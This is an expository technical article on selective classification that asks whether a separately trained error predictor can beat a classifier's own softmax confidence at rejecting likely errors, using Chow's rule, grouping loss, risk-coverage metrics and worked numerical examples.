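# Whether a separate error predictor can outperform a model's own posterior

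## What does it mean to predict errors better than the model itself?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Most modern classifiers also return a probability for every label. In a neural network, these probabilities come from softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The label with the highest probability becomes the answer, and its probability serves as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Because this estimate can be badly off, researchers have tried adding a second model, an *error predictor*, trained only to predict when the classifier will be wrong. A hospital could use these predictions to decide which scans a doctor should read in person. But an error predictor needs extra data and makes the system more complex, so it is worth adding only if it predicts errors better than the classifier's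 own probabilities do.

The *base model* is the classifier whose errors we want to predict. The *model's own posterior* is the set of label probabilities it outputs, and its *own confidence* is the highest of them, which much of the literature calls "maximum softmax probability". The *true posterior* is the actual probability of each label given the input, which is a property of the data. If 30% of scans identical to a given scan are malignant, the true posterior probability of malignancy is 30%, whatever the model outputs. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) found that "posterior probabilities" was used for both the model's outputs and the true probabilities, and listed this among the reasons people mistake one for the other.

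An error predictor estimates the *correctness posterior*, which is the true probability, given the input, that this particular base model's answer is right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define it as the true posterior probability of the label the model picked. Suppose the true posterior for a photograph is 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky". The correctness posterior is then 0.9 for a base model that answers "wolf" and 0.1 for one that answers "husky". The base model's own confidence is a competing estimate of the same probability.

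### Training an error predictor

To build an error predictor, researchers usually freeze the base model, run it on labelled examples it was not trained on, and mark each answer right or wrong. These marks become the labels of a new two-class problem, and the error predictor is any function fitted to them. The examples must be held out because a large network may get nearly all of its training examples right, and the few mistakes left to learn from would be untypical.

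*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) fits a separate error predictor for an image classifier trained on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Gogulapati took 1,000 fresh pictures and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum squeezed into a probability) to predict which ones the classifier got wrong. Its inputs were the classifier's confidence, the entropy of its posterior (how widely it spreads its probability), and, in one version, a distance between the picture's internal features and those of typical correctly classified pictures in the predicted class. Gogulapati used other pictures to set thresholds and run the final test. Because the classifier was about 93% accurate, the 1,000 fitting pictures contained only 76 errors, and a more accurate classifier would leave even fewer errors for fitting the predictor.

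One can also train the classifier and the error predictor together. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that this can produce a better combination, since the classifier doesn't have to fit examples that the system will reject. But joint training also changes the base model and therefore its mistakes, so a clean comparison of the error predictor with the model's own confidence requires freezing the base model.

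### Rejection, and a model that is calibrated but ranks badly

The main use for either score is *rejection*, which means withholding the base model's answer on doubtful inputs, either at a fixed penalty or by passing the input to someone else. An operator sets a threshold and accepts the answers that score above it. The share of inputs with accepted answers is the *coverage*, and the error rate among them is the *selective risk*. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows the trade-off between the two for a network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The selective risk fell from about 29% with every answer accepted to about 6% with the less confident half rejected.

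Own confidence did useful work there. An artificial example with four equally common groups of inputs shows where it can fail.

| Group | Share of inputs | Own confidence | True probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 25% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C | 25% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| D | 25% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

This base model is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Answers with confidence 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and answers with confidence 0.60 are right 60% of the time. Answers with confidence 0.80 come half from B, where 95% are right, and half from C, where 65% are right, so 80% are right overall. The model's expected calibration error, the standard summary measure, is therefore zero. This error is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence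 and accuracy.

Yet the model's own confidence is the same for B and C, although an answer in C is seven times as likely to be wrong (35% against 5%). The errors in confidence cancel across the two groups, a defect called grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier. Of the people to whom it assigns 0.6, 60% have cancer, but one subgroup could all have cancer while only 20% of another do.

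Suppose the operator wants to accept half of all answers. Group A supplies a quarter, and the other quarter must come from B and C. The model's own confidence doesn't distinguish B from C, so the operator draws from them at random, in equal parts, and the selective risk is 12.5%. A score that separated B from C would accept A and B, for a risk of 5%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is the *ranking error* at 50% coverage, the accuracy lost because a score accepts the wrong inputs. At 25%, 75% or 100% coverage the ranking error is zero, because B and C are either both accepted or both rejected. With the same base model and data, two scores can therefore differ widely in selective risk at one operator's coverage and not at all at another's.

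### Better probabilities or better order

A score can improve on own confidence by being a more accurate probability. The usual measure is squared error, also known as the Brier score: count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract the score, square the difference and average over inputs. If the correctness posterior at an input is q and the score is s, the expected squared error is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = q(1 − q) + (s − q)².

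The term q(1 − q) comes from chance and is the same for every score. The term (s − q)² is zero only when the score s equals the true probability q.

A score can also improve on the model's own confidence by ranking inputs better. At a given coverage, only the ranking affects rejection, because accepting 60% of answers means accepting the 60% with the highest scores, whatever the values of those scores. One measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

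The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, and lower is better. When scores tie, Gogulapati uses the expected risk under a random ordering of the tied examples. Geifman and colleagues also report *excess AURC*, which is the AURC minus that of the best ordering possible in hindsight.

The next table applies these measures to four scores for the same four groups. Two of the scores are deliberately distorted: one squares the model's own confidence (so 0.80 becomes 0.64), and the other halves the true probability.

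| Score | Squared error | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own confidence | 0.152 | 0.696 | 0.117 | 0.093 |
| Own confidence, squared | 0.180 | 0.696 | 0.117 | 0.093 |
| True probability of being right | 0.141 | 0.752 | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| True probability, halved | 0.302 | 0.752 | 0.098 | 0.073 |

Squaring the scores changes their values but not their order, so the squared error gets worse and the other columns stay the same. Halving the true probability gives a score that orders inputs as well as any score can but is a terrible probability estimate. For comparison, a constant guess of 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves from the pairwise definition of AUROC that any strictly increasing map of a score preserves its AUROC, while its squared error can rise or fall. Such a map also preserves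 AURC, since the accepted set at each coverage is unchanged.

The word "strictly" matters in practice because some calibration methods use maps with flat stretches, which give different scores the same value and so create ties. Histogram binning does this by design, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for rejection because the choice of which inputs to reject within a bin becomes random. Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step. With more than two labels, this can slightly reorder inputs, but Rabanser and Papernot found on CIFAR-100 that it improved calibration and left the excess AURC largely unchanged.

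Excess AURC compares a confidence score with a hindsight optimum that ranks every wrong answer below every right one. That ranking requires knowing how each case turned out, which no forecast can do. In the four-group example, ranking by the model's own confidence gives an AURC 0.093 above the optimum. Ranking by the true probability of being right, which is the best possible basis for rejection by Chow's rule, still gives an AURC 0.073 above it. An error predictor could therefore recover at most about a fifth of the excess. The rest is due to chance, since even answers with a 95% chance of being right are sometimes wrong.

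Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is a weighted average of errors, where each error has the weight −ln(1 − G) and G is the share of inputs that score no higher. An error at the median score has weight 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has weight 4.6. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive and propose averaging the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. They also object that AUROC does not account for the classifier's accuracy, and that excess AURC does not remove the influence of accuracy as intended. Those two objections matter much less when both scores rank the answers of one frozen base model, because accuracy is then the same for both and excess AURC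 subtracts the same constant from each.

### The exact question

For a given base model and source of inputs, an error predictor outperforms the model if its score has a lower expected squared error than the model's own confidence, or a lower selective risk at the same coverage. The predictor must be fitted to a finite number of answers marked right or wrong. Whether it can outperform the model depends on what information it has access to.

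"The model's own posterior" can mean all the probabilities the model outputs or only its confidence, the probability of its top label. Most comparisons use confidence, which omits how the remaining probability is distributed. A confidence of 0.80 may leave the other 0.20 on a single label or spread it over nine. An error predictor that reads all the probabilities can use this difference, and would then beat the model's confidence using only the model's own output.

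The right measure depends on how the predictions will be used. An operator who must send the worst 10% of cases to a specialist only needs the cases ranked by risk of error. If the operator instead weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of a referral, they need usable probabilities, because they will refer every case above a particular risk of error. If an error predictor lowers the squared error without changing AUROC, simply rescaling the model's own confidence might have achieved the same improvement.

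*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) sorts error predictors by the information they receive. The most restricted kind receives only the base model's prediction. Others also receive the input, and the richest receive representations of the input too. These can be *internal*, computed by the base model on the way to its answer, or *external*, supplied by another model, a sensor or a person. In the four-group example, an error predictor that receives only the base model's own confidence gains nothing, however much data it has, because it can't distinguish B from C. If B were photographs taken by day and C photographs taken by night, an error predictor that also received the image could tell them apart.

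External features can go further because they change the quantity being estimated, which becomes the correctness posterior given both the input and the extra information. Gollakota and colleagues mention a hospital that uses a bought-in X-ray model and also has doctors' observations and patients' histories. For the inputs in group D, 0.60 is the best estimate anyone can make from the image alone, but a patient's history might split them into cases where the model is nearly always right and cases where it is mostly wrong.

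However, more information does not guarantee a better score. In Gogulapati's experiment, a logistic regression given the model's own confidence, entropy and feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.881, while the model's confidence alone reached 0.923. The regression could in principle have ignored the other two inputs. Gogulapati notes that logistic regression fits the likelihood of the error marks, which is a different objective from ranking. With one dataset, one training run and 76 errors to fit, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in AUROC came from that mismatch and how much from the shortage of errors.

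## Why can no error predictor beat the true posterior?

Even an error predictor with unlimited data and a perfectly matched training objective would have limited usefulness. The limit comes from a rule for rejection that predates modern neural networks. Chow (1957) wanted the best possible system for recognising characters from a noisy signal, and treated the task as statistical inference, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings.

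### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c. Take a single input x and suppose we know its true posterior. If the system answers with label y, its expected cost is the probability that y is wrong, which is 1 − P(y | x). The cheapest answer is the most probable label. Rejecting costs c whatever the label turns out to be. The system should therefore reject when

1 − max P(y | x) > c

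and otherwise answer with the most probable label. When the two sides are equal, either choice will do.

The overall expected loss is an average of the expected losses at individual inputs, and the decision at one input doesn't constrain the decision at another. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss at every input therefore gives the lowest average that any rule based on the input alone can achieve. Tossing a coin between accepting and rejecting doesn't help, because a mixture of two expected losses is never lower than the smaller one. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states the rule for any measure of loss: reject when the expected loss of the model's output is at least c.

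Most work assumes that c is below 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues explain in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) that rejecting is then strictly better than predicting whenever the classifier is more likely to be wrong than right. With two labels, the more probable one is wrong at most half the time, so an optimal classifier would never need to reject if c were above 0.5.

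Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimum rejection rule and states that the error rate can be derived directly from the reject function, which gives the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly from t rejects additional inputs that each have an error probability of about t, so each extra percentage point of rejection removes about t percentage points of error. In the four-group example, lowering the threshold past 0.40 rejects group D. Rejections rise by 25 percentage points and errors fall by 0.40 × 25 = 10 points, from 21.25% of all inputs to 11.25%.

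If the probabilities are right, an operator can do this sum without labels. But a score that is only calibrated also predicts the error reduction correctly. Own confidence assigns both B and C an error probability of 0.20, so rejecting both should remove 0.20 × 50 = 10 points of error, and it does (1.25 from B and 8.75 from C). An operator can therefore forecast the error rate correctly at every threshold and still reject the wrong inputs.

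### When the base model is not optimal

Chow's rule chooses both the label and whether to give it, while an error predictor only decides whether to accept the base model's label. The derivation is nearly the same. Let e be the true probability that the base model's answer is wrong at a given input, which is one minus the correctness posterior. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of e and rejecting it has a loss of c. So for any base model, however inaccurate, the best decision is to reject when e > c, and the lowest possible expected loss at that input is the smaller of e and c.

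The table applies this to the four groups at c = 0.25.

| Group | True error probability | Error probability by own confidence | Best decision and its cost | Decision by own confidence and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | accept, 0.05 | accept, 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | accept, 0.05 | accept, 0.05 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | reject, 0.25 | accept, 0.35 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | reject, 0.25 | reject, 0.25 |
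| Average | 0.2125 | 0.2125 | 0.150 | 0.175 |

An error predictor that reads the input can reduce the loss by at most 0.025 per input here, all of it in group C. Moving the threshold on the model's own confidence wouldn't help, because rejecting group B along with group C raises the loss to 0.200.

Freezing the base model can raise the minimum achievable loss well above that of an optimal classifier, and no rejection score can close that gap. For the earlier photograph, the true posterior for "wolf" is 0.9, but the base model answers "husky". An error predictor can at best get that answer rejected, for a loss of 0.25, whereas changing the label to "wolf" would give an expected loss of only 0.10.

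Operators often don't know what a rejection costs in the same units as an error. They may instead have a target error rate, or a fixed number of specialists who can review a fixed share of cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three formulations of the problem:

- minimise the average cost, given c;
- maximise coverage, given a ceiling on selective risk;
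- minimise selective risk, given a floor on coverage.

The same kind of strategy is provably optimal for all three. The operator accepts answers whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and accepts those exactly at the threshold with some fixed probability. For a fixed coverage, this is because swapping an accepted answer for a rejected one that is less likely to be wrong lowers the risk without changing the coverage. The result also holds for an arbitrary frozen classifier. When all errors carry the same loss, the expected loss is e.

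Suppose the operator of the four-group model wants 60% coverage. The best policy accepts all of A and B, and each answer in C with probability 0.4, for a selective risk of 10%. The same policy gives the highest coverage possible with a selective risk of at most 10%. It is also one of the optimal policies at c = 0.35, where accepting and rejecting an answer in C have the same expected loss. The threshold of 0.35 is far above the 10% target because the target applies to the average over all accepted answers, and those in A and B have low error rates. With the model's own confidence as the score, the 10% target allows only 37.5% coverage, because that score cannot separate B from C, which together have a 20% error rate.

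All three policies use e mainly to rank inputs. Franc and colleagues call a score a *proper uncertainty score* if it is higher for one input than for another whenever the expected loss is higher. In the example, the model's own confidence fails this test because it ties B with C, even though their expected losses differ. They also prove that an error predictor trained to minimise squared error targets e, so it would learn e given enough data and a flexible enough function. Their second training method uses only comparisons between pairs of inputs. It minimises a smoothed version of a loss that, when no scores tie, is between half the AURC and the full AURC.

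### The price of a wrong estimate

In practice the operator has an estimate of e, which we can call ê. If e and ê are on the same side of c, the decision is right and the estimate's inaccuracy costs nothing. If c lies between them, the operator takes the more expensive option and overpays by the difference between e and c. Therefore

excess cost = average of |e − c| × [1 if c lies between e and ê, otherwise 0].

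Whenever c lies between e and ê, the distance from e to c is no greater than the distance from e to ê. This gives a simple bound:

excess cost ≤ average of |e − ê|.

In the example, the model's own confidence is off by 0.15 on both B and C, so the bound is 0.075, but the actual excess is 0.025. All of the excess comes from the error on C. The error on B adds nothing because 0.05 and 0.20 are both below c.

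The bound also limits how much an error predictor can improve on the model's own confidence. No predictor can go below the minimum loss, so the improvement is at most the average error of the model's confidence as an estimate of its probability of being right. If that average error is two percentage points, the predictor can reduce the loss by at most 0.02 per input at any c.

How much of the bound an operator loses depends on c. In the four-group example, the excess is zero up to c = 0.05, rises to a peak of 0.0375 at c = 0.20, where own confidence makes the operator indifferent about B and C, and falls back to zero at c = 0.35. At each input, the excess is |e − c| while c lies between e and ê and zero everywhere else, so integrating it over c from 0 to 1 gives (e − ê)²/2. The excess cost averaged over all values of c is therefore half the average squared distance between estimate and truth.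 A predictor with a lower squared error, the measure used to compare scores, thus saves money on average over all values of c, though it may save nothing at the one value a particular operator faces.

*Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (Denis and Hebiri, 2015) derives a matching formula for two labels and a fixed coverage. The excess selective risk is again the distance from the threshold, summed over the inputs wrongly accepted or rejected and divided by the coverage. At 50% coverage, the model's own confidence wrongly accepts half of C and wrongly rejects half of B, and each half is 12.5% of all inputs. With the threshold at 0.20, both distances are 0.15, so the excess is (0.125 × 0.15 + 0.125 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.075, the ranking error found earlier. The formula also has a term for accepted inputs where the classifier gives the less probable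 label. If the base model is frozen, an error predictor can reduce that term only by rejecting those inputs.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues made practical use of the fact that only the side of the threshold matters. If c = 0.2, we should give a label whenever its probability is above 0.8, and knowing the probability more precisely would not change that decision. They therefore trained one two-class classifier per label, penalizing the two kinds of mistake unequally, to decide whether that label's probability exceeds 1 − c. These classifiers can reproduce Chow's rule without estimating any probability.

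An error predictor can be trained the same way, with a penalty of 1 − c for accepting a wrong answer and c for rejecting a right one. Accepting then has the lower expected penalty exactly when e(1 − c) < (1 − e)c, which simplifies to e < c. At c = 0.25, accepting a wrong answer is penalized three times as much as rejecting a right one. This training concentrates on the boundary between accepting and rejecting, which is attractive when errors are scarce. However, the predictor must be retrained whenever the penalties change, a drawback Franc and colleagues point out for methods that fix the penalties during training.

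The guarantee no longer holds when we threshold the model's own posterior as if it were the true one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best error-reject trade-off when the posterior contains estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a model is overconfident when it answers "benign" and underconfident when it answers "malignant", a single threshold corresponds to a different true error probability for each answer, and using two thresholds can correct this. Per-class thresholds are already a simple error predictor that takes the predicted label and its confidence as inputs.

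### What the limit depends on

The limit applies to averages over all inputs, so a predictor can appear to beat it by chance in a single test. With only 100 test inputs from the four groups and c = 0.25, the model's own confidence would match or beat the true posterior in about one test in six, because few of the answers in C happened to be wrong in those tests.

The limit also depends on what information the input contains. Hendrickx and colleagues note that labels in a region may look random only because some features are missing. Suppose a patient's history splits group D into two equal halves, with error probabilities of 0.02 and 0.78. If the error predictor used the history, the operator would accept the first half, and the minimum cost would fall from 0.150 to 0.121. Chow's rule still holds, with the history as part of the input. Features that the base model computes from the scan can't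 lower the minimum this way, because they add no information to the scan.

The assumption that fails most often in practice is probably the constant cost of rejection. When a second model or a person handles the rejected inputs, the cost is the helper's fee plus its probability of error, which usually varies from input to input. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied cascades, in which a base model passes some inputs to a model that is more expensive to run. They proved that the best rule defers when the helper's probability of being right exceeds the base model's by more than the fee. If the helper is equally reliable on all inputs, this rule reduces to a threshold on e. A helper that errs on 20% of inputs of every kind and has a fee of 0.05 gives c = 0.25, as in the example.

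Another helper charges the same fee and has the same average error of 20%, but errs on 10% of inputs in A, B and C and on 50% in D, perhaps because the scans in D are blurred.

| Group | Cost of accepting | Cost of deferring (helper's error plus fee) | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | accept |
| B | 0.05 | 0.15 | accept |
| C | 0.35 | 0.15 | defer |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 | accept |

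The right decisions give an average loss of 0.1625 per input. An operator who knew e exactly, but treated the helper as equally reliable everywhere, would defer both C and D, for an average loss of 0.200. Group D has the highest error rate, but it should be the last group deferred to this helper. This case therefore fails Jitkrittum and colleagues' condition for a threshold on the base model's true probability of being right to be optimal. The condition requires that ranking inputs by that probability give the same order as ranking them by the base model's lead over the helper.

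One experiment tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The base model was a small general classifier, and the helper was a larger one trained on all the dog pictures and a varying fraction of the rest. When the helper was trained on all the pictures, a rule that compared both models' confidences did little better than one that used only the base model's confidence. When the helper was trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, the rule that compared confidences did significantly better, because the other rule kept sending non-dog pictures to a dog specialist.

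Comparing the two models' confidences means running the helper on every input, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore also trained a small network on held-out data to predict whether deferring would help, using only the base model's output probabilities. This network beat the base model's own confidence when the helper was a specialist, and again on CIFAR-100 when they gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the classes. Both models did very badly on those classes, so deferring such inputs was wasted effort. Much of what the network learned was where the helper does well or badly, so its success is not evidence that the base model misjudged its own errors.

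In the ordinary version of the same tests, with a general helper and clean labels, the base model's own confidence was hard to beat. Jitkrittum and colleagues offer a reason that also applies to error predictors. If the helper's outputs equalled the true posterior, predicting the helper's confidence would mean estimating the highest true posterior, which the base model was already trained to do. Without new data or other information, a second estimate is unlikely to improve on a sufficiently accurate first one, and it can be worse. With a helper trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, one of the learned rules overfitted badly, even though its network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units.

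Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that the true posterior of the labels is often not the most relevant quantity for deferral. It captures how ambiguous an input is, but deferral is useful only where the ambiguity favours the expert. An error predictor built for rejection at a fixed cost therefore has a different target from one built for deferral to a particular expert, and a fair comparison with the model's own confidence has to state which target it uses.

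### The perfect-ordering oracle

Papers on rejection often measure scores against a stronger standard than Chow's rule, the *perfect-ordering oracle*. This is the hindsight ordering behind excess AURC, with every right answer above every wrong one. If the base model's overall accuracy is a, the oracle's accuracy at coverage k is

1 when k ≤ a, and a/k when k > a.

An operator using the oracle accepts only right answers until coverage reaches the model's accuracy, a. Every further answer accepted is wrong. The four-group model has an accuracy of 78.75%, so the oracle's selective risk is zero at 50% coverage and 12.5% at 90%. Ranking by the true error probability gives selective risks of 5% and about 19% at the same coverages.

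Rabanser and Papernot describe the oracle as accepting the answers with the highest correctness posterior, which sounds like Chow's rule, but their formula assumes no label noise, so that every error is avoidable given perfect confidence. Under that assumption the correctness posterior is 0 or 1 at every input, and the oracle matches Chow's rule, but the two differ when labels are noisy. If a base model answers "benign" to a set of identical scans, 30% of them malignant, any score computed from the scan gives them all the same value, so it can't rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

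Jitkrittum and colleagues use a similar oracle for deferral, and say it is impractical because it depends on the label. At a high enough fee, it defers only the inputs that the base model gets wrong and the helper gets right. If inputs have ten equally likely labels and no pattern to learn, each model is right one time in ten where the two disagree. The oracle would defer exactly the cases where the helper is right and show a gain. Because the two models are equally accurate on these disagreements, no rule without access to the labels could gain anything.

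Rabanser and Papernot bound the distance between a real system and the oracle by a sum of terms for label noise, the limits of the base model, ranking error and the finite size of the test set. When the base model is frozen, ranking error is the term that a better score can directly reduce. In the four-group example, the model's own confidence falls 12.5 percentage points short of the oracle at 50% coverage. Ranking error accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the other 5 come from errors that nobody could predict from the input. At 25% coverage, the model's own confidence falls 5 points short, as would the best possible error predictor.

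## Where can the model's own posterior fall short?

If s is the model's own confidence at an input and q is the true probability that its answer is right, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (s − q)². An error predictor that reads the same input can reduce only the second term. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a result from the theory of probability forecasts to split that term further. Let m be the share of right answers among all inputs with the same confidence s. Averaged over inputs,

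squared error = average of (s − m)² + average of (m − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

The (s − m)² term is miscalibration, the (m − q)² term is the grouping loss, and the q(1 − q) term is noise that no predictor can remove.

The split works because s − q equals (s − m) + (m − q). Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, 2(s − m)(m − q). Among inputs with the same confidence, s − m is constant and m is the average of q, so m − q averages to zero and so does the cross term.

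For the four-group model, the calculation is as follows.

| Group | s | m | q | (s − m)² | (m − q)² | q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0475 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.2400 |
| Average | | | | 0 | 0.01125 | 0.140625 |

The total squared error is 0.151875, of which about 93% is noise. An error predictor that reads the same input can remove at most the remaining 0.01125, regardless of its size or how much data it has.

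An operator can't tell from the total error how much comes from noise and how much from poor probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a squared error of 0.15 could have perfect probabilities on a noisy problem or poor ones on a problem with almost no noise. Measuring the noise directly requires several independent labels for the same input, and most datasets have only one.

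The split also shows when the model's own confidence ranks inputs badly. It ranks them without error at every coverage only if q never falls as s rises. This requires that inputs with the same confidence have the same q, so grouping loss must be zero, and that m never falls as confidence rises. Grouping loss therefore always lowers accuracy at some coverage, while miscalibration doesn't lower it at any coverage as long as more confident answers are right at least as often.

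### Miscalibration and the order of rejection

Squaring the model's own confidence, as in the first example, introduces only miscalibration. The scores become 0.9025, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.36, but m and q stay the same in every group, so the grouping loss and the noise are unchanged, and miscalibration adds 0.028. Recalibration removes the miscalibration by fitting a curve from score to accuracy on held-out answers, which here would turn 0.64 back into 0.80. The fitted curve is already an error predictor, with the model's confidence as its only input. Fitting a curve in one variable takes far fewer labelled errors than fitting a function of a whole image.

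Whether recalibration helps with rejection depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Suppose each rejection incurs a loss of 0.25, so the operator accepts answers scoring above 0.75. With the squared score, only group A passes, and the average loss is 0.200. After recalibration, A, B and C pass, and the average loss falls to 0.175. But the operator could have achieved the same reduction by lowering the threshold on the squared score to 0.5625 (0.75 squared). If the operator instead accepts a fixed share of answers, recalibrating with an increasing curve doesn't help, because it keeps the inputs in the same order.

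The exception is a model whose accuracy falls as its confidence rises over some range. Suppose answers with confidence 0.9 are right 70% of the time, and an equal number with confidence 0.8 are right 85% of the time. An operator who accepts the more confident half has a selective risk of 30%. Isotonic regression, a popular recalibration method, fits the best curve that never falls. It would score both sets at 0.775, so the operator would choose among them at random, for a risk of 22.5%. A curve that could fall would rank the two sets correctly, for a risk of 15%. Rabanser and Papernot say isotonic regression leaves the accepted set unchanged, but this is true only where its curve has no flat stretches.

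Temperature scaling can change the order for a different reason. The constant that divides the raw scores is the temperature T, and a T above 1 makes the model less confident. For each label other than the top one, let r be its probability at T = 1 divided by the top label's. The confidence at temperature T is then

1 / (1 + sum of r^(1/T) over the other labels).

With two labels there is only one ratio, r, and an input with a smaller r has the higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature can't change the order of the inputs. With three or more labels, the sum can grow faster for one input than for another, which can change their order. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three labels.

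| Input | Raw scores | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.411, 0.294, 0.294 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.428, 0.414, 0.158 |

At T = 1, the first input's ratios are both 0.368 and add up to 0.736. The second input's ratios are 0.905 and 0.050 and add up to 0.955, so it has the lower confidence. At T = 3, the first input's ratios are both 0.717 and add up to 1.433, while the second's are 0.967 and 0.368 and add up to 1.335. The second input now has the higher confidence, so an operator would accept it first.

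At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top two raw scores, which is 1 for the first input and only 0.1 for the second. At high temperatures, it depends on the sum of the gaps between the top score and all the others, which is 2 for the first input and 3.1 for the second. Raising the temperature therefore favours inputs with one close rival over inputs with several moderately distant ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on which kind of input the model gets wrong more often, but the single number T is fitted to average confidence, not to that comparison. Rabanser and Papernot cite one earlier study that found temperature scaling improved rejection and another that argued calibration can make it worse.

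They underestimate how many pairs can swap when they argue that such swaps must be rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. In the example, the two confidences are equal at a temperature of about 1.72, but their order is reversed at every higher temperature. A fitted temperature of 2 would reverse this pair and every other pair whose confidences cross once between temperatures 1 and 2. Their measurements of excess AURC on CIFAR-100 are better evidence that the effect is small.

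### Grouping loss in trained networks

Grouping loss is harder to measure than miscalibration because it depends on q, which nobody observes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it. They sort inputs into bins by confidence. Within each bin, they fit a decision tree on features from the network's last layer before the output, which splits the inputs into regions to separate those the model gets right from those it gets wrong. They measure the model's accuracy in each region on inputs that weren't used to fit the tree. If regions in the same bin have different accuracies, the bin contains grouping loss, and the average squared distance between region accuracy and bin accuracy estimates this lower bound.

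This gives a lower bound because the regions may still mix inputs with different values of q. Suppose a tree splits the inputs with confidence 0.80 in the four-group example into two halves, one with 80% of its inputs from B and the other with 80% from C. Their accuracies are 0.89 and 0.71, each 0.09 from 0.80. Averaged over all inputs, the estimated loss is 0.5 × 0.09² ≈ 0.004, about a third of the true loss of 0.01125.

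The raw estimate needs to be corrected for chance and for binning. If every answer in a bin has an 80% chance of being right, there is no grouping loss, but the accuracies of regions with 12 inputs each will still vary by chance, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 12 ≈ 0.013. This is larger than the grouping loss in the four-group example. Binning also adds to the estimate because each bin combines slightly different confidences, so some of the spread in accuracy within a bin reflects information the model's own confidence already contained. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of both effects. In a simulation where they knew the true grouping loss, the corrected estimate was only slightly too low when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected one was much too high.

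They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated after isotonic regression, but it was strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. Its grouping loss was larger than its miscalibration. A vision transformer with slightly better accuracy had less grouping loss, so accuracy alone doesn't determine a network's grouping loss. When the researchers looked at the images, the regions seemed to differ in realism or type of rendition.

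The networks also had grouping loss on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, but little or none on the ordinary ImageNet validation images. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, BART Large, to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, using five of the ten topics in a Yahoo Answers dataset. They likewise found grouping loss on the five topics left out of training, but no evidence of it on the five used.

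The decision tree behind these estimates is itself an error predictor if it outputs the accuracy of the region an input falls into. Its squared error is then lower than that of the recalibrated confidence, by exactly the part of the grouping loss that the regions explain. On ordinary ImageNet images, this improvement was almost zero for a tree using the network's own features. A better predictor might improve more, since the estimate is only a lower bound and a tree can miss regions with complicated shapes.

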